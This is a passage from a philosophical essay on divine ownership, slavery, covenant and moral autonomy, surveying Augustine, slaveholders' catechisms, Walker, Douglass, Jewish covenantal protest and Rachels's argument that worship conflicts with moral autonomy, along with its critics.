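3. So no human being belongs to another.

The first step, that God owns everybody, gets most of the attention in sermons, but it does not by itself show that people are free from human masters. The owner of a block of flats can appoint an agent to run it, and the tenants then have to deal with the agent because the owner owns the building. In the same way, someone who believes that God owns everybody can also believe that he has put some people in charge of others. The conclusion therefore also needs the second step, that God does not share his place as master with anyone.

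The claim that people belong to God alone can also imply too much. If it ruled out obeying anyone else, children could ignore their parents and citizens could ignore the courts. Some believers have come close to accepting this. The Jewish historian Josephus describes a movement, founded by Judas the Galilean in the first century, whose members held that God was their only ruler and would rather die than call any man master. Most believers claim only that no one but God owns people or is owed unlimited obedience, so a parent or an employer may still give orders within the bounds God has set.

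A second idea, the classical theist view that God has no needs, explains why anyone should be glad to have him as their owner. Human masters want something from their slaves, whom Aristotle defined as living tools that serve their masters' ends. But in the Qur'an, just after saying that he created people to worship him, God says, "I want no provision from them, nor do I want them to feed Me" (51:57). Augustine likewise writes that God does not need our service, but we need his rule. So serving God cannot be exploitation, because he gains nothing from it.

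This answers a complaint about exploitation, but Pettit objects to the kind master for a different reason. Suppose the master in his example is so rich that he has no use for the slave's work and keeps him purely for the slave's own good. The slave is no longer exploited, but he still needs permission for everything. Serving God alone can give a believer standing among other people. If God is his only master, he can look any human being in the eye, because none of them owns him. That doesn't settle whether he can have any standing before God.

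### Augustine and the slaves of a good master

Combining these ideas did not lead the early Church to abolish slavery. Toni Alimi's *Slaves of God* (2024) shows how closely Augustine connected slavery to God with the slavery he saw around him. Alimi traces the connection partly to Lactantius, an earlier Christian writer who held that to worship something is to be its slave. In a short account of the book, Alimi explains that Augustine used this idea against Roman religion. He argued that the Romans, who prided themselves on their liberty, were slaves of false and abusive gods, and that their educated leaders were no better because they tried to make the gods serve them.

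Augustine also held that nobody is a slave by nature. In *The City of God* he says that God gave rational creatures dominion over animals and not over one another. Yet he explains slavery as a punishment for sin that God's justice permits. According to a 2025 review of *Slaves of God* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Augustine once owned slaves, as did his family and later the clergy of his monastic community, and he did not oppose slavery although he knew that other church fathers viewed it more critically.

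Alimi calls slavery to a benevolent God a "crucial premise" in Augustine's justification of chattel slavery. It could serve as one because, if the best thing that can happen to a person is to be the slave of a good master, then slavery as such cannot be an injury, and whether it is good or bad depends on the master and on what the slave gains. According to the reviewer's summary of Alimi, Augustine weighed a temporary loss of freedom against an eternal gain, so a Christian master who forced his slaves to convert might be leading them to real freedom. The idea that God needs nothing and rules people for their good was supposed to set him apart from human masters, but here it becomes a model for them.

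The reviewer objects that Alimi relies heavily on the sermons and says little about slaves' lives, and that Augustine's picture of people as God's slaves was less rigid than the book's title suggests. Augustine also used the idea to treat people of different ranks as equals, since he thought all people shared a common citizenship as slaves of God, and he criticised Roman imperialism for denying it. But another book, by Matthew Elia, supports Alimi's main finding. *Is slavery integral to Augustine's theology?* (Smith, 2025) reviews the two together, and both answer yes. Alimi has since gone further and read the language of slavery to God as evidence that God dominates people.

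### Walker, Douglass and the slaveholders' catechisms

American slavery offers a harsher test, because slaveholders and abolitionists both argued from God's ownership and left written records of how they did it.

In 1862 the Episcopal Church in the Confederacy had its own catechism for slaves, *A catechism, to be taught orally to those who cannot read*. Much of it is ordinary Christian teaching, and the text transcribed at Documenting the American South (1999) begins with dependence on God for existence. Children learned to answer that neither they nor their parents could keep them alive, and that God did so by giving them air, water and corn. Later they learned that loving their neighbour includes loving "my master and mistress", which means never lying to them or stealing from them and "always to do as they bid me". The words about masters are in square brackets, presumably so that a teacher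 could leave them out for free children. The catechism also taught that a child could disobey without the master knowing, but that God always sees.

Thomas Bacon, an Anglican minister in Maryland who owned slaves himself, argued in the 1740s in *Sermons Addressed to Masters and Servants* that religious instruction would make enslaved people more obedient. William Meade, a future bishop of Virginia, reprinted the sermons in the 1810s, and abolitionists later quoted them under Meade's name. Bacon told slaves that God had set their masters over them "in his own stead", that masters were "God's overseers", and that idleness towards a master was therefore a fault against God himself. He accepted that God owns people completely but denied that this frees them from human masters. In his sermons, God's ownership became a reason to obey the master, even when only God could see them.

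David Walker, the son of a free mother and an enslaved father, denied that God had appointed any overseers. In *Walker's Appeal, in Four Articles*, which he published in Boston in 1829, he wrote that God is "the sole proprietor or master of the WHOLE human family" and will not "admit of a colleague". Leviticus based God's claim on the exodus and so protected Israelites, but Walker extended it to everyone God made. If masters ever free their slaves, he wrote, the slaves should not thank them, because freedom is their natural right. They should thank the Holy Ghost, "who is our rightful owner".

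The exclusivity argument has a practical use here. A slave freed by a kindly master might feel that he owes him deference for life, but Walker tells him that he owes his liberator nothing. Walker also thought that serving God could oblige people to fight. He had contempt for any man who would not fight under "our Lord and Master Jesus Christ" to be delivered from slavery, though he told his readers to wait until they saw their way clear. When copies of his Appeal reached North Carolina, legislators responded by tightening the laws on freeing slaves and making it a crime to teach slaves to read and write.

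Reading mattered because the dispute was over what God had said, and slaveholders controlled access to the Bible. *Slavery and the Constitution*, published in 1849 by the Boston abolitionist William Bowditch, quotes Charles Colcock Jones, a Georgia minister who wrote the most widely used catechism for slaves. Jones insisted to planters who were nervous about his mission that he kept religion separate from slaves' "civil condition". To show that Paul had done the same, he quoted 1 Corinthians 7 as far as "the Lord's freeman" and then wrote "&c." He left out Paul's instruction not to become slaves of human beings, and slaves who could not read had no way to look it up.

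Harriet Beecher Stowe (1853), in *Is the System of Religion Which Is Taught the Slave the Gospel?*, a chapter of her *Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, showed where the theory that masters are God's overseers breaks down. Jones's catechism taught slaves that God would punish anyone who took a second husband or wife while the first was living. Stowe imagines a woman taught this catechism whose owner dies. The estate sells her away from her husband to the other end of the country, and her new master orders her to take another man. If she obeys, she commits adultery. If she refuses, she disobeys God's overseer. A master's authority must have limits if it comes from God, but the slaveholders' preachers told slaves to submit without telling them what the limits were. Northern Christians made a similar complaint about *Sambo and Toney*, a tract that urged slaves to obey their master "in all things". In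 Log College Press' *Scriptural Duties of Masters*, the critics say that this sets the master's will above God's and perverts a verse in Colossians. Their difficulty was that the verse itself tells slaves to obey "in all things".

The teaching seems not to have persuaded many of the slaves who heard it. Jones recalled preaching to a large congregation on Paul's letter to Philemon, about a slave whom Paul sends back to his owner. When he condemned running away, half the audience got up and left. Of those who stayed, some told him afterwards that there was no such letter in the Bible, and others that he preached to please the masters. These people had been hearing sermons on obedience for years, and many of them could evidently tell God's commands from their owners'. Stowe quotes a slaveholder who said that religion had been worth more on his plantation than a wagon-load of whips, but she reports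 this at second hand and wanted her readers to be appalled. Jones's account is better evidence, because it was embarrassing to him.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, offered a way to tell them apart. In the appendix to his 1845 autobiography, he writes that he recognises the widest possible difference between "the Christianity of this land, and the Christianity of Christ", and that to accept one as good is to reject the other as wicked. He observes that the man who takes his wages on Saturday teaches him the way of salvation on Sunday, and that churches that would expel a sheep-stealer welcome a man-stealer. Earlier in the book he describes his master, Thomas Auld, tying up a lame young woman and whipping her while quoting a verse from Luke, which says that a servant who knows his master's will and does not do it shall be beaten with many stripes. The master in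 that parable stands for God, so Auld was putting himself in God's place.

Walker appeals to who owns people, while Douglass appeals mainly to how those who claim to speak for God behave. Douglass's test is more useful to someone who cannot check the Bible herself, but it requires her to trust her own judgement of right and wrong before she accepts anyone's report of God's will, which is already a good deal of moral autonomy. Without that autonomy, serving God alone protects her only if the person reading the Bible to her is honest.

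Belief in God as sole master gave some enslaved people a reason to deny that anyone else owned them, and the lawmakers' reaction suggests that this was dangerous. But other believers, who read the same scriptures, used the same doctrine of God's ownership to keep them enslaved.

### Does submission to God train people to submit?

Daphne Hampson, a British theologian who left Christianity because she thought it incompatible with feminism, objects to the relation between God and believer itself. In *Theology and Feminism* (1990), she argues that Christians imagine God as high, powerful and male and think believers should be humble and receptive. In worship they rehearse a relation of superior and inferior that they then find natural at home. The New Testament makes this connection explicit in the letter to the Ephesians, which tells wives to submit to their husbands "as to the Lord" and, a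 chapter later, tells slaves to obey their masters as they would Christ. Bacon drew on the passage about slaves in his sermons, and husbands could cite the one about wives.

Some theologians reply that the Christian God gave up power. In Philippians, Christ "emptied himself, taking the form of a slave", an idea known as *kenosis*, from the Greek for emptying. Hampson allows that this may be a good lesson for men, who have tended to think in terms of hierarchy and domination. But she writes that self-emptying is "far from helpful as a paradigm" for women, because they have been expected to efface themselves all along.

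Sarah Coakley, an Anglican theologian and priest, answered Hampson in "Kenosis and Subversion", an essay in *Swallowing a Fishbone?* (1996), which Hampson edited. Coakley agrees that Christians have used talk of self-emptying to keep women in their place. But she thinks that feminists who reject all vulnerability accept an ideal of the invulnerable, self-sufficient man that they had good reason to distrust. Her alternative is silent, contemplative prayer, in which people stop trying to control the encounter and wait. Coakley holds that this gives God's power, which does not force or batter, room to change and enlarge them. She says that this is no invitation to put up with abuse. She distinguishes the silence of prayer from the kind a bully imposes, and expects it to give people the courage to speak out.

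Coakley's case, like Walker's, depends on yielding to God alone. The woman at prayer has no husband, priest or overseer standing in for God, unlike a child reciting answers at an adult's dictation. If Coakley is right, submission to God does not have to teach people to submit to each other, and Hampson's charge cannot be true of every form of submission to God. But a person who prays alone must rely on her own discernment to judge whether the power she is yielding to is gentle, and someone whose family has already taught her to doubt her judgement is the least likely to have that discernment. Coakley offers an argument and describes a practice, but gives no evidence about what usually happens to people who take it up.

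Hampson does not offer such evidence for her side either. The claim that worship makes people servile is partly psychological, and history gives examples on both sides. Bacon expected worship to have this effect, but half of Jones's congregation walked out. Such examples cannot settle all of Hampson's objection. Even if submission to God made every believer bolder with her husband and her employer, Hampson would still think it wrong for an adult to let something outside herself govern her life, however gently.

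## Covenant, consent and protest before God

Hampson pictures a believer who lets someone else govern her life. Many Jewish thinkers would say this leaves out what the believer may say back. A covenant is a solemn agreement that binds both sides, and the God of the Hebrew Bible makes several. On the covenantal view, people have dignity before God because they are parties to such an agreement, who consent to it, argue about it and can hold God to his side.

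Ancient Near Eastern kings made treaties in which a vassal swore exclusive loyalty to a stronger king, the suzerain, who undertook, at least implicitly, to protect him. Jon Levenson, a Harvard scholar of the Hebrew Bible, interprets Israel's covenant with God on this pattern. According to *Love God*, Commonweal's review of his book on the subject, he takes the command to love God as first of all a demand for loyalty, since nobody can feel an emotion on command. A vassal could complain if his suzerain abandoned him, but he was seldom in a position to refuse the treaty.

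Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, points out in *The Sinai Covenant* (Rabbi Sacks Legacy) that God did not ask Noah or Abraham to agree to the covenants he made with them. Only the covenant at Sinai, where God gave Israel the Torah (his law), depended on human consent.

### Abraham bargains over Sodom

In Genesis 18, God asks himself whether to hide what he is about to do from Abraham. He decides to tell him, because Abraham is to teach his descendants to do what is just and right. God says the outcry against Sodom is so great that he will go down and see whether it is true. Abraham, whose nephew Lot lives there, steps forward and asks whether God will sweep away the innocent with the guilty, even if there are fifty innocent people in the city.

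God agrees to spare all of Sodom for the sake of fifty righteous people. Abraham, calling himself "dust and ashes", then shrewdly asks whether God would destroy the city for lack of five. God agrees to spare it for forty-five, and then for forty, thirty, twenty and ten. God leaves, Abraham goes home, and by the next morning Sodom is burning.

Abraham's main argument is a question, which Sefaria translates as "Shall not the Judge of all the earth deal justly?" God has promised him nothing about Sodom, so he appeals to justice, which he assumes they both recognise. He also trusts himself to judge whether something God might do would be unjust. So at least one biblical hero keeps his own moral judgement when he approaches God.

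It is harder to say what Abraham achieves. Enter the Bible's *Genesis 18:16-33 God Consults with Abraham* notes that God says "if not" about the outcry, which suggests that he has not yet made a final decision. A classical theist would reply that a perfectly just God would never have killed the innocent with the guilty, whether or not anyone objected. On this view, Abraham changes nothing, and God lets him argue so that he will learn about justice and can teach it. This protects God's goodness but turns the negotiation into a lesson. If Abraham does influence God, he is more of a partner, and the innocent of Sodom owe their chance partly to his courage. In the next chapter, God rescues Lot because he "remembered Abraham", which favours this second reading.

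Four chapters after the bargaining, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham sets out to do so without protest. An angel stops him at the last moment. Jews call the episode the Akedah, or "binding", and have long disagreed about whether to imitate the Abraham who bargained or the one who obeyed.

### The mountain overhead

According to Exodus, the Israelites stood at the foot of Mount Sinai to receive the Torah. The Hebrew can also mean that they stood underneath the mountain, and Rav Avdimi reads it that way in the Babylonian Talmud (Shabbat 88a). He says God overturned the mountain above them "like a tub" and told them that if they accepted the Torah, excellent, and if not, "there will be your burial" (Steinsaltz Center translation, 2012).

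Rav Aha bar Ya'akov replies that there are good grounds here for a "notification of coercion", in the translation given in Sefaria's *Shavuot*. In Talmudic law, a man under pressure to sell could undo the sale by declaring before witnesses that he was acting under duress. My Jewish Learning explains that, according to the medieval commentator Rashi, a Jew whom the heavenly court accused of neglecting the commandments could plead that God had forced the covenant on his people.

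Rava answers that the Jews accepted the Torah again, willingly, in the days of Ahasuerus, the Persian king in the Book of Esther. He cites a verse from that book in which the Jews "ordained, and took upon them" a practice. The practice is the festival of Purim, which celebrates their escape from a massacre, but Rava takes the verse to mean that they confirmed what they had taken on at Sinai.

Rava grants the objection and looks for an acceptance that was not forced, though he could have said that God's commands need no consent or that a promise forced by God is binding. An article in Azure, an Israeli journal, criticises scholars who assess the biblical covenant by modern theories of consent. The warning is fair for the Bible, but the worry about coercion is older than those theories, since Rav Aha raised it in the fourth century.

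Later commentators tried to reduce the coercion. The Tosafot, medieval glosses printed beside the Talmud's text, ask why Israel was threatened when it had already said "we shall do". Yeshivat Har Etzion's *He Overturned the Mountain upon Them* gives their answer, that the people might have gone back on their word when they saw the great fire on the mountain. On this reading, the threat held them to a promise they had made freely. But a threat meant only to prevent a change of mind still compromises the consent.

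On the same page of the Talmud, Resh Lakish says that God created the world on condition that Israel accept the Torah, and would otherwise have returned it to chaos. This could serve as another defence, because the mountain may then have been a warning and not a threat. When a surgeon warns a patient that she will die without an operation, her consent is still valid, because the surgeon did not give her the disease. But God, unlike the surgeon, set the condition himself, and in Rav Avdimi's story he is also holding the mountain over the people.

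Rabbeinu Tam, a twelfth-century French authority, held that the revelation at Sinai was itself coercive, because nobody could calmly consider an offer while God was speaking directly. In Esther's day, he says, the Jews accepted the Torah out of love for the miracle that had saved them. Irving Greenberg, an American Orthodox rabbi, reports this view in *Voluntary Covenant* (1982) and asks whether gratitude for a miracle isn't coercive too. He answers that the rescue from Egypt was unmistakable, while the one in Esther looks like luck and palace intrigue, and the book never mentions God. The Jews of Esther's day were therefore free to see God's hand in their rescue or not. On this account, people can freely consent to God only when he stays hidden, even if he never threatens anyone.

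But in the many centuries between Sinai and Esther, prophets condemned Israel for breaking the covenant and God sent the people into exile. If the people had a good defence all along, the punishment looks unjust. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, replied that God had given them their land on condition that they keep the Torah, and could expel them for breaking that condition whether or not the Torah otherwise bound them.

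Their descendants could not consent either. The Talmud derives their obligation from Deuteronomy, where Moses makes the covenant also with "those who are not here with us today", but this asserts that later generations are bound without explaining why. Greenberg compares circumcision, which marks a boy before he can accept or refuse, to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. But Ulysses ordered his men to tie him up, while a baby gives no such order and can at most be glad later that he was bound.

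### An argument about an oven

In a Talmudic story about human authority (Bava Metzia 59b), the sages debate whether an oven cut into tiles, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer rules that it cannot, and the other sages rule that it can. When his arguments fail, he calls for miracles. A carob tree moves, a stream runs backwards, and the walls of the study house begin to lean. Rabbi Joshua rebukes the walls for interfering. In Chabad's version, the walls do not fall, out of respect for Rabbi Joshua, but they stay leaning, out of respect for Rabbi Eliezer.

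Then a heavenly voice announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua stands and quotes Deuteronomy: the Torah "is not in heaven". Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that the majority decides, so the sages ignore heavenly voices. Years later, someone asks the prophet Elijah what God did at that moment. In Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, Elijah answers that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

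The sages claim authority to decide what the law means, but they never claim to be wiser than God. Similarly, a court applies a statute as the legislature passed it, and the judges may ignore a drafter who writes in to explain what he meant. So on this point the sages can outvote God, which Abraham could not do.

The sages' scriptural support is shaky, though. When Moses says in Deuteronomy that the commandment is not in heaven, he is reassuring the people that it is within their reach. The verse in Exodus that the sages cite for majority rule is a warning against following a crowd into wrongdoing, and they take their rule from a few words at its end. Their authority to interpret therefore depends on their own interpretation, and God's smile is the only independent sign that they were entitled to that authority.

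God also keeps the power to punish the sages for how they treat a colleague, even though they may overrule him on the purity of an oven. That day they burn everything Rabbi Eliezer has declared pure, and they ostracise him. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* tells how his tears and prayers then ruin the crops and bring about the death of Rabban Gamliel, the head of the court. Jeffrey Rubenstein, a scholar of Talmudic stories, comments there that God accepts majority rule but does not accept it as an excuse for causing pain.

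### Surrender or partnership

Joseph Soloveitchik (1903–1993), the leading thinker of American Modern Orthodoxy, prized both the creative scholar and the obedient one. In an early essay he described the master of Jewish law as a partner of God in creation. In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965) he wrote that the covenant's validity rests on free negotiation and the equal rights of both parties. But he thought that a religious person must also know how to accept defeat, because God asks people to give up what they most want, as he asked Abraham for Isaac. In his essay "Catharsis" (1978), Soloveitchik imagines a bride and groom, passionately in love, who have waited for their wedding night and then draw back from each other because the law of menstrual purity forbids them to go on. He regards their retreat as heroic because he thinks human greatness lies in mastering oneself as much as in conquering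 the world.

David Hartman, his student and the founder of a research institute in Jerusalem, thought that surrender had taken over Orthodox life. Hartman (2011), in *Shavuot and the Meaning of the Covenant*, asks whether the story of Sodom or the Akedah defines Judaism, and chooses Sodom. He says that God gives up sole authority over history when he asks whether he can hide his plans from Abraham. Hartman concedes that the plea failed and the city burned, but he cares more that Abraham felt entitled to ask and that God had to respond. He also argues from revelation that a command is a sign of respect for human intelligence, because commanding people would be pointless if they could not understand God.

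In the Shalom Hartman Institute interview *Covenant and Moral Sensibility*, Hartman gives the example of an *agunah*, a woman who cannot remarry because her husband has not given her a religious divorce, perhaps because he has vanished or out of spite. He says traditional Jews may pity her, but they follow the example of Abraham's silence at the Akedah, the binding of Isaac, and suppress their outrage in deference to the law. Hartman thinks outrage is the better response.

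Hartman does give the Akedah a place, as the moment when people meet a tragedy they cannot understand and decide to go on. But this changes the story, because a bereaved father has suffered something, whereas God ordered Abraham to do something terrible. Resignation may be wise in the first case, but it is much harder to defend in the second. Soloveitchik's newlyweds are a milder example of the second case because they alone bear the sacrifice the law requires of them, while the *agunah* suffers for the rabbi's surrender.

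Other Orthodox thinkers believe Hartman has put human beings in God's place. David Ellenson (2020), in his commentary on Hartman's main book, *A Living Covenant*, reports that some colleagues sharply criticised him for this, and that Hartman openly admitted to being selective about the tradition. According to Kavvanah's *Rabbi Elinatan Kupferberg responds to Prof Aaron Koller on the Akadah* (2020), Kupferberg emphasises the opposite side of the tradition, obedience. He finds the obedience of the Akedah at the heart of Deuteronomy, and presents an Orthodox view on which morality comes entirely from listening to God.

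Greenberg went further than Hartman, because he thought that the Holocaust had broken the covenant's authority. *Voluntary Covenant* argues that an officer may order a soldier into danger but cannot morally order anyone on a suicide mission, and can only ask for volunteers. By making the Jews his witnesses, God exposed them and their children to murderous hatred and did not protect them, so in Greenberg's view he can no longer command them. Nor can he enforce the covenant by punishment, since no threat in the Torah is worse than what Jews now know they risk by remaining Jews. Yet most survivors did remain Jews. They had children, studied Torah and built a state. Greenberg concludes that the Jewish people, released from their obligations, took them on again out of love, this time as the senior partner in the covenant.

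Berger (2005), in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, doubts that Greenberg has thought through the idea of a voluntary covenant. He asks what it can mean to fear God once he is our equal, and whether the Torah's punishments still apply. He also notes that, by tradition, someone without a duty to pray cannot discharge that duty for others, which is one reason women may not lead certain services. If every Jew is now a volunteer, that reason disappears. Greenberg might welcome that result, but the questions about fear and punishment are more damaging, because he wanted to renew the covenant, not replace it with a voluntary association. According to Evolve's *A Self-Limiting God*, Greenberg has softened his earlier talk of a broken covenant and now says that God has been withdrawing in stages since biblical times to make a voluntary one possible.

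Levenson keeps the idea of God as suzerain, which Greenberg gives up. In his account, Israel really does choose to serve God, but it was already obligated to do so. A woman who decides to look after her ageing mother is in a similar position, since the decision is her own but it would have been wrong to decide otherwise. This gives the simplest answer to Rav Aha. Duress can invalidate an agreement that creates an obligation, but if Israel was already obligated, its consent didn't create the obligation and only made it Israel's own. Consent then no longer explains why God may rule, so Levenson's account needs another reason.

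On Levenson's view, protest also makes sense because God is lord. In *Creation and the Persistence of Evil*, Levenson (1988) discusses Jeremiah's question about why the wicked prosper. Jeremiah wants God to drag the wicked off like sheep to the slaughter, not to give him a theory of evil. Praying like this, as Job also does in his way, makes sense only if God could act and ought to. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Winking at sin*, Levenson says that the worshippers openly acknowledge God's failure but treat his absence as an interruption that their pleading may yet end.

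### Holding God to his word

God's covenant promises can constrain him even though he is all-powerful. A sceptic will object, with Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan* (1651), that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". But God makes these promises to people, and only the person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it. A promise also binds when nobody can enforce it. A man who promises a dying friend that he will look after her dog owes it to her, although she will never know whether he does and nobody else heard him.

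Biblical characters rely on this. After Israel worships a golden calf, God proposes to destroy the people and start again with Moses. Moses reminds him that he swore an oath to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob by his own self, and God relents. In the Talmud's expansion of the plea (Berakhot 32a), Moses says that an oath sworn by heaven and earth might pass away when they do, but God swore by his own name, which lasts for ever.

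The covenant therefore lets people make claims on God, while the kind master's slave can make none on his master. In "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a town full of generous people who have no rights. They receive plenty, but none of them can claim anything as their due. Feinberg thought that the ability to make claims lets people look others in the eye, and that it may be what we mean by human dignity. Abraham at Sodom can only appeal to justice in general. Moses has a better standing before God because he can claim what God has promised instead of begging for it.

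Pettit's account requires that people can contest power effectively, so a claim without a remedy is not enough. Hartman himself notes that God could have silenced Abraham. Abraham got a generous hearing because God chose to give him one. The sages in the oven story come closer to having a real check on God's power. They resemble a devolved parliament, which makes its own laws in its own field because the central government has undertaken to respect them. But if God took this power back, the sages would have no court to appeal to.

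Greenberg sees the problem and answers that love between unequal partners requires the stronger to give up using his strength, which he calls a "binding renunciation". But that renunciation still depends on God's faithfulness. In Publishers Weekly's *Exploring God's Covenant*, Greenberg said that God did not intervene in the Holocaust because he had committed himself to letting humans take full responsibility. If so, God kept that promise while Jews pleaded for rescue, and they had no way to release him from it.

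The weaker party's one sanction is to walk away. Greenberg quotes the Yiddish poet Jacob Glatstein, who wrote that the Jews received the Torah at Sinai "and in Lublin we gave it back". An old rabbinic comment, which Greenberg also quotes in *Voluntary Covenant*, suggests that God could lose something if they left. In it God tells Israel that he is Lord when they are his witnesses and "not, as it were, Lord" when they are not. That would give Israel some leverage, as a vassal has when his overlord needs his loyalty. The rabbis wrote "as it were" because the thought made them uneasy, and a classical theist has to reject it altogether, since a God who depends on nothing would lose nothing if his witnesses left.

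## Whether worship and fear displace moral autonomy

Abraham argued with God over Sodom and won several concessions. In *God and Human Attitudes*, the philosopher James Rachels (1971) held that a consistent worshipper could not have argued with God, because worship requires unconditional obedience, which nobody who acts on her own moral judgement can promise to anyone. He concluded that there cannot be a God.

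His argument depends only on what worship is and what a moral agent is, not on suffering, science or any other fact about the world. It would therefore hold however well God treated people.

### Rachels's argument, step by step

Rachels revised the article in 1997 as *God and Moral Autonomy*. With its middle premise split in two, the argument is this:

1. If any being is God, that being is worthy of worship.
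2. To worship a being is to accept that it has an unqualified claim on one's obedience.
3. A moral agent cannot accept that anyone has such a claim.
4. So no being is worthy of worship, and no being is God.

The first step rests on the idea that "God" is a title, like "president", rather than a name. Just as whoever is president of the United States can veto legislation, whoever holds the title "God" is perfectly good, wise and powerful, and worthy of worship. A mighty being who lacked any of these qualifications would not be God.

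To defend the second step, Rachels compares worship with the investiture of an English prince, who kneels and swears to be the monarch's "liege man of life and limb". The kneeling is only a convention, but the ceremony gives the prince a role, as a wedding does for a bride and groom. A worshipper takes on the role of God's child, made for God's purposes and answerable to him, and this role outranks all her others. Just as a prince who puts his own interests before the queen's is no longer her liege man, someone who sets her judgement against God's has stopped treating him as God. Rachels therefore sees Abraham's bargaining over Sodom as a lapse, and points out that Abraham himself begs the Lord not to be angry.

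The third step draws on a tradition that Rachels traces from Plato to Kant, in which a moral agent acts on precepts she can approve on reflection. She may take advice, and even follow it blindly when she is ignorant or short of time. But she cannot adopt a general policy of following someone's directions whatever they are, because she would then have given up moral thinking. Rachels thinks this is true whether she hands her judgement over to the law, to custom or to Jehovah.

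### Why God's goodness does not settle it

Most believers would answer that a perfectly good God commands only what is right, so obeying him never conflicts with morality. Rachels objects that we must use our own moral judgement before we can recognise anyone as God. Nobody counts as God unless he is perfectly good, and we can only find out whether a being is good by asking, among other things, whether his commands are right. If a command seems wicked to us, that is a reason to think the speaker is not God.

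This is a good point, but it proves less than Rachels needs. In a footnote he treats a being's goodness as a hypothesis, which many good deeds and no evil ones would confirm. It can be reasonable to keep a well-confirmed hypothesis despite an observation that seems to count against it. A woman whose doctor has treated her carefully for thirty years has some reason to take a prescription that looks wrong to her, and she is using her own judgement when she trusts him. So people must judge God good before they trust him, but it doesn't follow that they can never reasonably trust him when a command first looks wrong. The worse the command looks, the less their trust can justify obeying it, just as thirty years of good care wouldn't justify taking rat poison if the doctor prescribed it.

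Another reply is that sin has corrupted people's consciences, so they should rely on God's word instead. Rachels answers that anyone who does so has still made one moral judgement of her own, that whatever this being requires is right. Others say that conscience is God's voice. Rachels objects that God would then be giving people an illusion of self-government while he manipulated their thoughts "from without". Aquinas would reject the phrase "from without", since he thinks God moves the will as the source of its power to choose. But this reply works only if a will that God moves is still free, as Aquinas claims.

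### Quinn: checking the signature

Philip Quinn, an American philosopher of religion, attacked the third step in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975), claiming that Rachels's argument is unsound and that the puzzle behind it is not very hard to dispel. According to Roberts's *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Quinn's collected papers, Quinn distinguishes putting moral conditions on obeying God from putting conditions on believing that a particular command comes from God. A believer can obey God without conditions and still be careful about what she accepts as his command. Similarly, a bank can promise to pay every cheque its customer signs and still inspect the signatures.

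Rachels replies that even if God never orders anything against conscience, the worshipper has committed herself to giving up her moral judgement if God asked her to. Roberts reports Quinn's answer that a theist can deny God could command just anything, because the idea of God is the idea of a morally perfect being. On that view, the worshipper's commitment never puts her conscience at risk, because God could not order her to do wrong.

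Quinn's reply defeats the argument as Rachels states it, since a moral agent can accept an unqualified claim on her obedience if that claim could never require a wrong act. But a believer also needs a way to tell which commands are God's. The bank compares a signature with a card on file. If the believer instead tests each command by asking whether it seems right to her, God can ask her to do things on which she had no moral view, such as resting on the Sabbath, but he can never correct her, because whenever they seemed to disagree, she would conclude that someone else was speaking.

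Quinn also allows that a believer faced with a command that seems wrong may decide she was mistaken about its being wrong. According to Roberts, Quinn thinks she still acts autonomously, because she reaches that decision within her own way of thinking. This option lets God teach her something, but it removes the guarantee that she will never do what she now considers wicked.

### Deferring to God and deferring to a doctor

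Jeffrie Murphy, an American philosopher of law, also rejects the third step. In *Kantian Autonomy and Divine Commands* (1987), he points out that autonomy in Kant's sense cannot mean doing whatever one feels like, or following any careless notion of what is rational. He proposes that an autonomous person decides what to do on the best moral reasons available and acts on that decision. Divine command theorists hold that acts are obligatory because God commands them. If they are right, "God commands it" is the best moral reason there could be, and a person who acts on it is autonomous. Anyone who denies without argument that it could be a moral reason is assuming that the theory is false.

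Murphy shows that Rachels assumes something he needed to prove. But on Murphy's definition, whether someone is autonomous can depend on facts outside her. One woman hands her judgement over to God and another hands hers to a party leader, in the same spirit and with the same confidence. If God exists and the divine command theory is true, only the first is autonomous. Rachels would say they have done the same thing, because he thinks autonomy lies in how a person decides. Murphy admits he has not given a positive defence of divine command theory, which would require reasons to believe in God.

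More recently, Frederick Choo argued in 2022 that a worshipper who submits to God recognises a supreme moral authority, and that people submit to other authorities without losing their autonomy. Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, replies that ordinary deference is always provisional. A patient told to stop smoking can ask his doctor why, and a convicted man can ask the judge to justify the sentence. Ruloff takes Rachels and the philosopher Scott Aikin to mean that a worshipper must set aside her convictions and automatically do what God commands, without asking for reasons. Choo had anticipated something like this, and said that the worshipper uses her own judgement when she decides that God deserves worship. Ruloff answers that this is beside the point if she can't ask for reasons afterwards.

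Ruloff's argument is sound for worship as he defines it, but many worshippers would not recognise his definition. Abraham asks God for justice at Sodom, and David Hartman built a theology on that episode. Moses talks God out of destroying Israel. These believers deny the second step of Rachels's argument. However, being allowed to ask is different from being allowed to refuse. The patient can listen to his doctor's reasons and go on smoking. Job asks God for reasons at length, but God gives none when he answers from the whirlwind.

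### Adams: from slave to friend

Robert Adams, a philosopher who defended a divine command theory, thinks God wants a different kind of obedience from the one Rachels describes. His *Christian Liberty* (1988) borrows three terms from the theologian Paul Tillich. Under autonomy people are their own law, and under heteronomy they are subject to a law that is strange and superior to them. Under theonomy, in Tillich's words, "the superior law is at the same time, the innermost law of man himself". Tillich's idea is unrelated to the later Christian political movement of the same name (*Why Wait for the Kingdom?*, First Things).

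In John's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that he now calls them friends rather than slaves, because a slave does not know what his master is doing. Adams infers that slavery here means having to do things without seeing the point of them. God's friend sees the point and shares in the project. She also has discretion. Paul, for example, gives no fixed rule about eating food offered to idols and tells Christians to consider what will help others. Adams thinks much of Christian ethics similarly involves weighing several real considerations without a formula. A person who cannot see why something matters is unlikely to know how much it matters, so blind obedience would make her bad at doing what God wants.

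Adams therefore denies the second step, at least if unqualified obedience means obedience without understanding. He also has doubts about the ideal behind the third. *Human Autonomy and Theological Ethics* (Adams 2016) argues that people have good reason to want some kinds of autonomy, but not some of the kinds that matter most in theories of moral obligation. The kinds worth wanting need not conflict with a theological ethics.

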